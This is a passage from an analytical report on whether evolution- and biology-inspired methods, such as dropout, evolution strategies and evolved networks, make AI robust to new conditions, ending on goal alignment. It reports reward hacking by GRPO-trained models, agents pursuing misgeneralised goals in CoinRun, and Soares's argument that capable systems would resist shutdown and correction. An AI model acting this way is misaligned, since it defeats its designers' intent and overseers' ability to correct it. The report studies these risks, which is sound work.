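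The gain therefore extended to scenarios that were not used in the design. But these scenarios changed only the amount of each familiar task. No vehicle broke down, and no new kind of task appeared. Whitacre and Bender (2011), in *Pervasive Flexibility in Living Technologies through Degeneracy Based Design*, argue that a varied set of parts is also more likely to include one that turns out to have a new use. The fleet model cannot test this, because its list of tasks is fixed.

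The model also left out the cost of designing more types of vehicle and the savings from buying many identical ones. But a planner might not need to change much of the fleet. In one set of runs, robustness improved considerably even though only a fifth of the fleet could depart from the redundant design.

### Dropout and sex

Dropout is a training method that disables a new random selection of a neural network's units (its simple computing elements) at each step, often half the units in the middle layers. The remaining units produce an answer, and gradient descent adjusts their parameters. Twenty units that can each be present or absent give 2²⁰, or about a million, different thinned networks that share the same parameters. After training, all the units work together. If each unit was present half the time during training, the program halves the strength of the units' outgoing connections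 so that the next layer receives about as much input as it did during training.

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) explain in *Dropout* that randomly dropping units during training stops them from adapting too closely to one another. For example, one unit might learn to overshoot while another learns to correct it, which could work on the training examples but fail on others. If either unit may be dropped at any step, each has to be useful alongside many different sets of other units.

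In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues compared dropout to sexual reproduction. They drew on mixability, a theory by the biologist Adi Livnat and his collaborators. Sexual reproduction keeps breaking up combinations of genes. According to the University of Haifa's description of the theory, selection then favours gene variants that perform well in many combinations, rather than the best particular combinations. Hinton and his colleagues inferred that achieving a function in several ways, each relying on a few co-adapted genes, is more robust than achieving it in one way that relies on many.

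The analogy helped to inspire dropout, but dropout's success is not evidence that the theory of sex is right. The method has no parents, offspring or population, and gradient descent takes the place of selection. Researchers measured error rates on new examples. In sorting news stories by topic, dropout reduced the rate from 31.05 to 29.62 per cent. Srivastava and colleagues also report improvements in vision, speech recognition and computational biology. New examples in tests like these usually come from the same source as the training examples, so the tests involve little or no distribution shift.

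Evidence about changed conditions is more mixed. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) applied dropout to reinforcement learning. The tests included 500 unseen levels of Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, and unseen images of body tissue. Dropout improved on the ordinary method in both tests, but only when combined with a correction for the fact that dropout makes a network behave differently in training than in use. In one of the two tests, scores rose about as much in training as on the new cases, so it is unclear whether the method improved generalisation in particular. On Atari video games, dropout without the correction hardly helped.

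According to *High-Rate Mixout* (2025), dropout can also do harm when engineers add it after pretraining, because it can disrupt what the model has already learned. The paper favours a related method that randomly resets parameters to their pretrained values during further training. This method helped with unfamiliar kinds of images only when it reset a large share of the parameters.

*STLM Engineering Report* (Hillier, Guertler and colleagues, 2024) found that dropout still reduces overfitting on small datasets in language models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Dropout may also help when data is plentiful, but the paper found that the existing explanation for that benefit does not hold for language models. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that dropout during one stage of training helped a model with 135 million parameters keep what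 it had learned when researchers later retrained it on something else. Retaining earlier learning in this way is closer to what this report means by robustness than a lower error rate on familiar material, but the model is tiny by current standards.

### A copy of the visual cortex

In 2020, Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues copied part of the brain more literally. Their VOneNet puts a model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, in front of an ordinary image-recognition network. The model uses filters that respond to edges of particular widths and orientations, with settings based on measurements from monkeys. It imitates the responses of two types of cell and adds random noise that grows with the strength of the response, as in real neurons. The model stays fixed while the rest of the network learns from ordinary photographs.

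The table gives the share of images that three versions of one network, ResNet50, classified correctly.

| Version | Unaltered photographs | Adversarial images | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| With the cortex model | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Trained on adversarial images | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

The cortex model protected the network against adversarial images almost as well as special training did, with a smaller loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The network had not been trained on altered images, so this is a real gain on disturbances outside its training. But the adversarial alterations were very small, and against common corruptions such as blur, snow and heavy compression the average gain was only 1.2 percentage points, much less than an engineer would expect from the adversarial scores alone.

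*Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions in CNNs* (2021) found that different versions of the cortex model helped against different corruptions. When the researchers combined the answers of networks with different versions, the group did better than the ordinary network in every category of corruption. This looks like degeneracy, since the networks did the same job with different weaknesses, although the brain does not combine whole networks. In 2025, Marques and two colleagues added a model of the earlier stages between the eye and the cortex. The resulting network was more robust than the ordinary one on a combined test of adversarial images, corruptions and unfamiliar styles of image. The approach also added to the benefit of training on artificially varied images, so the two methods can be used together.

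### Recovering from damage

An animal with an injured leg soon finds a way to limp. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a similar ability. They copied the behavior rather than any known mechanism in the animal's nervous system.

Before the robot walked, a computer spent about two weeks simulating an undamaged copy of it and produced some 13,000 gaits. These differed in how much of the time each leg touched the ground, and the program recorded each gait's simulated speed. After the robot was damaged, it tried the most promising gait and measured its actual speed. If the gait did badly, the program lowered its speed estimates for that gait and similar ones, then chose a different kind next. The search stopped when a gait's measured speed was at least 90 per cent of the highest speed then predicted for any other gait.

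The robot recovered from five kinds of damage, including broken and missing legs, usually in less than two minutes. The same method let a robotic arm keep dropping a ball into a bin despite 14 different kinds of joint damage. The program used no list of possible damage and did not diagnose what was broken, so the gain in robustness extended to damage that nobody had specified in advance.

However, a repertoire can help only if it contains something that still works. Varying how the robot used each leg prepared it well for leg injuries, but would help less with a faulty camera. A few bad attempts were also harmless on a laboratory floor but could be dangerous for a car at a junction. In a less artificial trial in 2018, Konstantinos Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues had a damaged robot learn while it made its way past obstacles, without a person carrying it back to the start after each attempt.

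Robots can also learn to cope with damage by more conventional means. In 2025, the company Skild AI reported that it had trained a single controller in simulation on 100,000 robot bodies, and that the controller could adjust to jammed wheels and broken legs. This is closer to the anticipate-and-train approach that Lehman and colleagues criticise. It seems to work well when a broken robot resembles one the controller trained on, though the evidence comes from the company itself.

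Neural cellular automata copy regrowth instead, and are the closest software equivalent to the flatworm. Alexander Mordvintsev, Michael Levin and colleagues described them in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020). Each image is a grid of cells, and each cell holds 16 numbers. Four set the cell's colour and transparency, and the rest carry signals. At each step, about half the cells, chosen at random, update their numbers using only their own state and the states of their immediate neighbours. All the cells use the same neural network of about 8,000 parameters, which gradient descent adjusts until a single starting cell grows into the desired picture, such as a lizard.

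The researchers first trained the network only to grow pictures, but many pictures kept changing after they were complete and fell apart. They then trained it to keep finished pictures stable. Some of these pictures could regrow missing parts without any training on damage, while others grew out of control when cut. Finally, the researchers erased random circles from pictures during training, which made regrowth much more reliable, and the pictures could also regrow after cuts of other shapes.

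The lizard thus also regrew after some damage that the designers had not used, but only when the damage was missing cells. The same research group later showed that a few cells with a different network could disrupt the others, for instance by making the lizard lose its tail. The lizard is also only a picture, with no body to feed or move. *Regenerating Soft Robots through Neural Cellular Automata* (2021) tested regrowth in simulated robots, which regained part of their shape and some of their ability to move.

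### Learning modelled on development

Engineers usually fix a network's parameters after training, partly because further training on new material tends to overwrite what the network has already learned. In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, Erden and Faltings (2025) propose a remedy from developmental biology. A growing brain produces more connections than it needs, then prunes the excess. Erden and Faltings argue that machines should learn the same way, by repeatedly adding structure where they need it and removing what proves unnecessary.

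Suppose a program has to learn when a lamp is lit. It first detects the lamp lit while the switch is on and a radio is playing, and it creates a unit that requires both. When it later detects the lamp lit while the radio is off, it drops the radio requirement. If the lamp is dark even though the switch is on, the unit records everything else present at the time, such as a blown fuse and an open window, as a possible reason. Further observations rule out the window. If the rule still fails in some cases, the program can create new units that specify when it applies.

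This procedure protects old knowledge because removing a requirement from a rule never excludes a case that the rule already covered. If the program stops requiring the radio to be on in its rule for when a lamp is lit, the rule still covers the cases where the radio was on. Ordinary gradient descent lacks this safeguard because a step that reduces the error on new examples may increase it on earlier ones. However, the mathematical guarantee covers only individual units, not the whole system.

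Erden and Faltings also describe a network that grows where training examples conflict. In XOR, one of the functions in Parter and colleagues' circuits, each input must raise the output when the other input is false and lower it when the other is true. Examples therefore push an input's connection in opposite directions, and training can stall. The network then adds a unit at that connection so that the other input can reverse the first one's effect. Erden and Faltings suspect that repeating this leads to the best possible solution, but they have not proved it.

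That paper reports no experiments of its own. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Continually Learning Structured Visual Representations via Network Refinement with Rerelation*, tested the pruning method on handwritten digits, presented one class at a time. Accuracy fell from 85 per cent with three digits to 50 per cent with all ten. They did not compare it with other methods for preventing forgetting because, they said, those methods rely on stored examples or clear boundaries between tasks.

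In *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, Erden (2026) improved how the program describes shapes, made the missing comparison, and varied how often each digit returned during training. The table shows the final accuracy on all ten digits, where guessing would give 10 per cent.

| Method | Digits return regularly | Long gaps between returns | Each digit appears in one block only |
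|---|---|---|---|
| Erden's system | 87.4% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Ordinary neural network | 66.1% | 18.0% | 10.0% |
| Network that protects important parameters (SI) | 87.9% | 61.9% | 10.4% |
| Network that rehearses 80 stored images | 91.1% | 87.6% | 75.4% |

The network that protected its parameters forgot much of each digit and relearned it when the digit returned. This made it seem to do as well as Erden's developmental system while digits returned regularly, but the forgetting became obvious once the digits stopped returning. Erden's system also forgot, but much less. On a harder test with 26 letters, it kept 30 per cent accuracy when each letter appeared in only one block, while the ordinary networks did no better than chance.

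However, the network with 80 stored images was more accurate than the developmental system on digits under every schedule. Where storing a few examples is easy, the biological method has not yet shown a practical advantage in accuracy. Its other benefit is that people can draw and inspect what each unit has learned.

Erden also altered the test images without retraining the system. Shifts of one or two pixels, rotations of five degrees and a 20 per cent change in size had little effect on accuracy, but it fell steadily with larger changes because the system judges shapes partly by their position in the image. The system's main advantage is therefore that it keeps old knowledge while it learns. So far it has worked only with simple black-and-white shapes.

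### Mechanisms and the rest of the organism

A mechanism that helps an animal may work only because of other parts of the animal. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, adjust how large numbers of neurons behave when circumstances change. *Enhancing learning in spiking neural networks through neuronal heterogeneity and neuromodulatory signaling* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Mei and Ramaswamy, 2024) argues that neuromodulators' usefulness depends on the diversity of the neurons they reach, because different types respond differently. An engineer who correctly copied a neuromodulator's role into a network of identical units might therefore get little of its benefit. The paper proposes, but does not test, a design that combines neuromodulatory signals with diverse neurons.

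Several of the trials support this objection. When Whitacre and colleagues stopped the vehicles from changing tasks, degenerate and redundant fleets did equally badly. Overlapping abilities didn't help without a way to detect a shortage and reassign the vehicles. Dapello and colleagues found that every part of their cortex model contributed to its robustness, including the noise, which an engineer might have left out as a defect. Erden's pruning method also needed a suitable description of the image. When he removed the coarser levels and kept only the finest details, accuracy on digits fell from 87 to 73 per cent.

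However, the cortex model worked without the rest of a brain, and dropout helps networks that have nothing resembling reproduction. These mechanisms needed certain other components, but engineers could supply them. Cully and colleagues' robot likewise had a simulator to build its repertoire and a sensor to measure its speed. People had also decided that it should recover walking speed.

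## Engineering trials that run selection on machines

Engineers who run selection on programs don't need to know in advance which mechanisms matter for robustness, as they would if they were copying one. The mechanisms that evolve depend on the tests, and most trials so far have used the same kind of task throughout.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are training methods that perturb a model's parameters at random and move towards the better-scoring variants, without computing gradients. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to fine-tune language models, meaning that they trained finished models further on a particular task. In each round, the program makes *N* copies of the model, whose parameters are θ, and adds noise *σε* to each copy. Here *ε* is a fresh list of random numbers, one per parameter, and *σ* sets the size of the noise.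 The program scores every copy and converts the score to *Z*, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the round's average. The update is

θ_new = θ + *α*(*Z*₁*ε*₁ + *Z*₂*ε*₂ + … + *Z_Nε_N*)/*N*

where *α* sets the step size. If one copy did well with a higher value of some parameter and another did badly with a lower value, both push that parameter up. The program then discards the copies. Unlike a natural population, this one shrinks to a single member after every round, so it keeps no lasting diversity.

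Evolution strategies raise the average score of a model's perturbed copies, which can differ from the score of the model itself. Suppose one setting of the parameters scores 10, but nine in ten of its perturbed copies score nothing, so their average is about 1. Another setting scores 7, and nearly all its copies score 6 or more. Evolution strategies favour the second setting because small changes to it do little harm. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Joel Lehman and others on a network with nearly 167,000 parameters. In that experiment, evolution strategies produced models that tolerated parameter changes better than models produced by a method that improved a single solution.

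Tolerance of parameter changes resembles an organism's tolerance of mutations, which differs from tolerance of new environments. Evolution strategies add noise to the model's parameters, but the questions still come from the same source. If every copy relies on a clue that holds throughout training, all of them will score well until the clue stops working, and then all of them will fail. Some theorists think that organisms came to tolerate mutations as a by-product of tolerating heat and cold. Engineers who hope that evolution strategies will produce general robustness need the reverse to happen, with tolerance of parameter changes leading to tolerance of new environments, and there is less reason to expect that. Qiu and colleagues suggest that their models should also resist adversarial attacks better, but they base this on earlier work.

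Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. They trained seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared evolution strategies with two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and gradient descent makes the better ones more likely. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent with evolution strategies, but no higher than 0.5 per cent with reinforcement learning. They used the same settings for every evolution-strategies run but tuned the settings for each reinforcement-learning run.

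They also trained a model with 7 billion parameters to give short answers, using a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was small or absent, models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce a few meaningless symbols. This is reward hacking, in which a program earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Models trained with evolution strategies did not do this, even without a penalty. Their rewards also varied less across four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004 or 0.008, depending on the settings, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

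Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a hacked solution seldom has many good solutions around it, so its perturbed copies score badly on average. This is plausible for hacks that consist of odd strings of symbols, but not for every hack. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), some of them from the same laboratory, used evolution strategies to train models to judge whether they knew an answer. They warn that a model rewarded only for judging itself correctly could give wrong answers on purpose and claim ignorance every time, so they also rewarded correct answers. Four runs on one task are weak evidence that evolution strategies generally prevent reward hacking.

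### Replications and forgetting

Two other groups also compared evolution strategies with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used Qiu and colleagues' program on two small models and four sets of mathematical problems. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 percentage points. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) trained a newer model on four tasks. Evolution strategies did slightly better than GRPO on all four when run for 300 rounds. The table gives the accuracy on Countdown in the three studies.

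| Model | Study | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Hoy and colleagues | 74.5% | 78.6% |

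On the Llama model, evolution strategies did about equally well in both studies, but GRPO did more than twice as well in Abdi and colleagues' version. Much of the original advantage of evolution strategies may therefore come from how the researchers set up GRPO. The replications still confirm the more surprising result, that a search with only 30 copies per round can usefully train a model with billions of parameters.

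All these tests used new questions of the same kinds as the training questions. Keeping earlier abilities also matters for robustness, because familiar conditions often return. To check whether a model kept them, Abdi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on Countdown and regularly gave it HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations for everyday descriptions. With evolution strategies, progress on Countdown had nearly stopped after about 200 rounds, but accuracy on HellaSwag kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best level. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady.

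Training with evolution strategies can make a model forget some of what it knew, but the loss does not affect every ability. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in turn, with 100 rounds of evolution strategies for each. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 78.3. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, evolution strategies raised the score from 79.7 to 81.9 per cent, and GRPO lowered it to 78.4. Evolution strategies also helped with tasks that the model had not yet trained on. Accuracy in chemistry rose from 63 to about 69 per cent before the chemistry training began.

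Hoy and colleagues explain much of this as a random walk. Moving a large model's parameters in most directions barely affects its performance on the task, so the scores give no information about those directions, and the noise in them never quite averages out. After *T* rounds, the squared distance the parameters have moved is about *α*²*dT*/*N*, where *d* is the number of parameters. With *α* = 0.00075, *d* = 4 billion and *N* = 30, the formula gives distances of 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400, which match what Hoy and colleagues measured. The corresponding distances for GRPO were 1.0 and 1.8.

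This resembles a lineage's drift across a neutral network of genotypes. The changes don't affect performance on the trained task, but they may damage abilities that nobody is testing. A larger population would drift less because *N* is in the denominator, but reducing the distance to a tenth would take 100 times as many copies.

Researchers disagree about whether drift causes the forgetting. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that, under suitable training settings, a model's weights could move a long way while the model kept most of its other abilities. It attributes the earlier results to overfitting on small training sets, and Abdi's and Hoy's groups both used only 200 examples per task. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that accumulated drift makes the plain method "ineffective and unstable" for large language models, but it also proposes a rival method.

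Park and colleagues tested models furthest beyond the training material. They asked models trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew the answers. In one model with 3 billion parameters, the share of "yes" replies that came with a wrong answer fell from 54 to 30 per cent. They report that the improvement carried over to other question sets, languages other than English and invented facts that a model had recently learned. A machine that can tell when it does not know something might leave an unfamiliar mushroom alone. But the models still only had to answer short factual questions, so the tests changed only the content of a familiar task.

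### Pictures from selection and from training

Training with evolution strategies optimises a fixed score, whereas natural selection has no fixed target. On the website Picbreeder, people bred pictures without needing a goal. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next 15. If an egg began to look like a teapot, the visitor could start breeding teapots. Each picture came from a small neural network that calculated each point's colour from its position and distance from the centre. Random changes affected the network's structure as well as its parameters, so networks could grow over the generations.

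Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took the network that produced one such picture, a skull. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same structure but random starting parameters, to produce the same picture. The two skulls looked identical. The researchers then drew each unit's activity at every point of the picture, which showed how each network built the skull.

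The evolved network represented the skull's symmetry early and reused it. The trained network produced a patchwork that became symmetrical only at the output. Changing one parameter of the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changes to the trained one mostly distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation "unified and factored" because it represents each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the trained network's organisation "fractured and entangled".

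This comparison is good evidence that identical behaviour can come from very different mechanisms, but the sample is tiny. The paper examines the skull in detail and two more pictures in an appendix, out of thousands that visitors bred. It also does not isolate selection as the cause, because the evolved networks grew from simpler ones and people with a good eye for pictures selected them. Kumar and colleagues say they are not arguing for Picbreeder's search over ordinary training, and they expect evolution towards one fixed target would often produce the same disorder.

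Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is indirect. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials but got the total wrong in three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues accept that such mistakes may disappear in larger models. They think the internal disorder could remain, but we can't tell whether it would from their results with a picture of a skull.

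*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026), by two members of the same team, tests whether the difference matters when the picture has to change. In one test, they trained each network only on the area around a skull's mouth, first to open the mouth and then to close it, and repeated this 30 times. The evolved network kept the rest of the skull nearly intact, while the ordinary network's skull gradually broke down. The evolved networks also forgot less when trained to turn a butterfly into something like a fly, change the butterfly's colours or remove an apple's stem.

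The researchers had produced these four changes by adjusting single parameters of the evolved networks, which might have given those networks an unfair advantage. So they also used an image-editing program to make a smaller nose and a different open mouth. The evolved network still forgot less, although not every change they tried this way worked as well. But when they trained the networks to draw a large X on one side of the skull, all of them forgot badly.

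A smaller experiment by Lehman and Stanley shows why the kind of change matters. They built a network by hand to calculate |*x*|, which turns negative numbers into positive ones, as max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), so that both sides of the graph were part of one symmetrical design. They then repeatedly changed the slope, training only on positive numbers. When the slope changed in small steps, the hand-built network was much better than ordinary networks at keeping the negative side correct. When the new target was a sawtooth, which did not fit the design, it forgot more than they did. The advantage of varied goals in Parter and colleagues' simulations had the same limit.

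*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that engineers can get some of this organisation without breeding anything. The researchers kept an evolved network's pattern of connections, reset its parameters and trained it by gradient descent. The retrained network was partly organised, with many symmetrical features. They could also make ordinary networks more organised by removing units that duplicated one another, but only if the network had close to the right number of layers for the picture. This suggests that network structure explains part of the difference between the skulls.

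Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training instead. A second network learned to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity, and the first network scored better when its activity was easy to compress. This made the units behind a butterfly picture more regular. It also helped a small language-model-type network learn division with remainders modulo 97. The network typically needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve unseen problems as one with a standard penalty on large parameters. This count excludes training the second network, and the unseen problems came from the same fixed set as the training problems. Like the penalty on connections in Kouvaris and colleagues' simulation, this method steers training towards solutions that may generalise. Lehman and Stanley co-wrote the paper, while Do and colleagues are a separate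 group.

### Worlds that change during training

Open-ended search keeps producing new problems as well as new solutions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method that applies part of this idea to two-player games. One program, the student, learns by reinforcement learning. MAESTRO keeps a population of opponents and, for each opponent, a collection of levels on which the student has high regret. Regret is the gap between the student's score and the best score it could have achieved. A racetrack blocked by a wall causes no regret, because nobody could finish it, so the method favours levels that are hard but possible.

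MAESTRO chooses a level and an opponent together. A narrow track may be easy against a slow car, and a fast car may be easy to beat on a wide track, but a fast car on a narrow track may be difficult. As training went on, the racetracks gained more sharp turns and levels of the shooting game LaserTag gained more walls. Samvelyan tested the students on LaserTag levels designed by people and on copies of Formula 1 circuits, none of which had appeared in training. The 2023 conference paper reported that MAESTRO outperformed several other ways of choosing levels and opponents in both games.

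These are real tests of generalisation, and they vary the environment, which evolution strategies do not do by themselves. But a Formula 1 circuit only rearranges familiar bends, and the car handles as before. Regret can also guide the search only through levels that the designers' generator can produce, so it could not have prepared the student for ice on the track unless somebody had included ice. The method might suit KataGo, whose weakness remained partly because its attackers lacked variety, but these trials did not include Go.

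*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes an experiment at Harvard's Kempner Institute that used no score. Researchers put simple programs with small neural networks into a world of square cells, where the programs had to find food and water. Those that gathered more left more offspring, whose networks had random mutations. No program learned during its life. One world had 1,024 by 1,024 cells and 10,000 inhabitants.

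When food and water were far apart, programs with good sensors, such as a compass, reliably evolved long journeys between them. In small worlds, useful behaviour sometimes appeared and then vanished because of bad luck or because a harmful mutation spread. Large worlds were more stable because more of the population survived such accidents. This is a population's robustness to chance events, similar to the advantage of releasing many animals instead of a few.

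The researchers varied the sensors and the size of the world between runs, but John describes no test that put evolved programs in a world with different rules. A simple first test would be to move travellers with a compass to a world where the water lies in the opposite direction. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says it is not meant to provide a new way of engineering AI in the near term.

### Deliberately imperfect models

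Another way to borrow from evolution is to keep many different models in use. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, proposes repeatedly making random changes to the parameters of a group of trained models. The changes make the average model worse, but when conditions shift, one of the altered models may suit the new conditions better than the original. The method gives more weight to whichever models have recently been accurate.

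Suppose a trained model has learned that a quantity rises by 2 for each unit of some cause, while altered copies of the model use 1.4, 1.7, 2.3 and 2.6. If the true figure jumps to 2.5, the original is wrong by 0.5 and the best copy by only 0.1, so the group resembles a lineage that hedges its bets by producing varied offspring.

Kruijssen supports the idea with four theorems. In unchanging conditions, a single model trained on enough data approaches the best performance its type can achieve, so random changes do not help. If conditions jump unpredictably, a single model trained on past data keeps accumulating errors, and no other single model with the same information could avoid this. By the fourth theorem, a group of mutating models accumulates strictly less error than any single model.

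Just after a jump, nobody knows which copy has become the best, and the group needs some results before it can shift its weights. The guarantee therefore protects against repeated small losses, as in forecasting, but not against a fatal first mistake. A single model could also learn from the new results, so engineers would want to compare the group with a model that retrains quickly.

In tests on artificial data, the mutated group contained the best model after about 80 per cent of the changes. Choosing the best model afterwards favours any varied group, so the better combined predictions that Kruijssen also reports are more important. The benefit was greatest when the models mutated at about the same rate as the conditions changed, and he outlines a controller that could adjust the mutation rate. But all the tests used linear relationships whose coefficients jumped by unpredictable amounts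 in unpredictable directions, and the list of things that could change stayed fixed. A new cause, or a relationship that stopped being linear, would have been a harder test.

### The cost of repeating evolution

If small experiments do not produce general robustness, engineers might need selection on a much larger scale. In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation evolution used to produce human intelligence. She estimated that all the nervous systems alive at one time perform roughly 10²⁵ operations per second, and multiplied this by about a billion years to get around 10⁴¹ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. Cotra's estimate for evolution is about 200 trillion times as large, and it leaves out the bodies and surroundings that a simulation would also need.

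Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom gave the main reply in 2012. They argued that engineers aiming for intelligence could skip much of the work natural selection did, such as waiting for animals to grow up or going through billions of years of evolution that didn't lead toward intelligence. But they also pointed out a survivorship problem. Anyone estimating how much computation evolution needed must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, so evolution may have needed extraordinary luck as well as computation.

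Recent trials show that selection can be run with far fewer computing resources. Earlier evolution strategies often used 10,000 or more copies per round on models with at most a few million parameters. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies for models with billions of parameters, probably in part because earlier training had already given those models most of the abilities they needed. Their method also uses less memory than gradient-based training. The Kempner team ran tens of thousands of evolving programs for millions of time steps on single graphics processors.

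Such shortcuts are easiest to justify when engineers know what they want. Building a program to solve arithmetic puzzles does not require simulating a billion years of evolution. It is much harder to say which parts of evolution's history were unnecessary for robustness to conditions that nobody has listed. In Parter and colleagues' simulations, the benefit came from changing goals, so an engineer who fixed the goal to save computation would have lost that benefit. Walsman asks whether a virtual octopus would need a simulation on the scale of the whole world or only a small, well-designed one, and says that researchers do not yet know.

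## Whether goals stay robust as well as abilities

A change of conditions can affect what a system is able to do, what it tries to do, or both. If a delivery robot cannot find its way around a new town, it probably stops and somebody has to fetch it. But suppose it can find its way and has learned to take parcels to the nearest red door, because all the customers in its training had red doors. It will then deliver parcels to strangers, quickly and with no sign of trouble. A loss of ability can also be disastrous, for instance in an aircraft, but a system that keeps its abilities can use them to pursue the wrong result. The more able it is, the more harm it can do in this way, and a very able one might also get round people's attempts to correct it.

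Researchers call an AI system aligned if it pursues the goals people intend it to have. A goal here is a result that the system's behaviour tends to bring about in varied conditions, whether or not the system wants anything.

### Two goals that fit the same training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines goal misgeneralisation as competent pursuit of an unintended goal outside the training distribution. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the classic example, a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it in random places, the trained agents still got past the obstacles, but ran to the end and ignored the coin. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers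 reversed the proportions, the agents still collected all the keys, although they could use only half.

A low score in a new level could also mean the agent is playing badly. To rule this out, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also measured how well agents did at the suspected wrong goal. In the paper's version of the key game, an agent could reach at most three chests in the relevant levels, so carrying more than three keys suggested it gave keys too much priority. The results indicated that the agents had kept enough ability to pursue the wrong goal.

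*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the underlying problem goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose developers train a program to label code as correct or faulty, using labels from human checkers. The program might learn to find faults, or to predict what the checkers will say. Both goals lead to the same labels on code that the checkers can judge, but to different labels when the faults are too subtle for them. The paper proves that training in an ambiguous environment can lead to goal misgeneralisation. More examples of the same kind do not help, because every one fits both goals. Kouvaris and colleagues' gene networks had a similar problem when they evolved towards only three target bodies.

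### The argument from contraception

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that human evolution produced the same split between abilities and goals on a much larger scale. Natural selection favoured apes with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success at passing on their genes by having offspring or helping relatives who shared those genes. The apes could not reason about genes, but hunger and sexual pleasure led them to do roughly what fitness required. Humans can reason about genes, yet they did not adopt genetic fitness as their goal. They invented condoms and went on eating for pleasure. Their abilities, however, extended far beyond ancestral conditions, and people reached the Moon without having been selected for rocket engineering.

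Soares expects something similar in AI. He thinks that at some point a system will become highly capable in subjects far from its training, and that the good behaviour its developers saw earlier will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

Soares expects abilities to generalize better than goals because many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to spread it both benefit from knowing how mosquitoes behave, and no experiment on mosquitoes will make either of them change their aim. A learner can correct factual errors when its predictions fail, but an unintended goal that fits the training produces no such failures. Soares adds that an able system will usually have a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can achieve most goals better if it keeps running. He isn't reassured when language models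 answer moral questions well, because a system can know what people value without pursuing it.

CoinRun supports the modest claim that good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, without relying on the analogy with evolution. The argument also includes a much stronger claim, that a powerful AI will by default depart from its intended goals far enough to cause a catastrophe. Contraception supports this only if the analogy is close, and Soares himself accepts that people, who can foresee the problem, have a better chance of avoiding it than natural selection did.

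### What selection favoured

Kaj Sotala replied in 2023 that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the thing selected. If a breeder lets only pale moths reproduce, we can calculate the fitness of the gene for paleness, but it would be odd to say the breeder is selecting for fitness rather than for pale moths. In nature the favoured trait keeps changing. Dark peppered moths became common in English industrial cities because soot made them harder for birds to see, and pale ones returned when the pollution declined.

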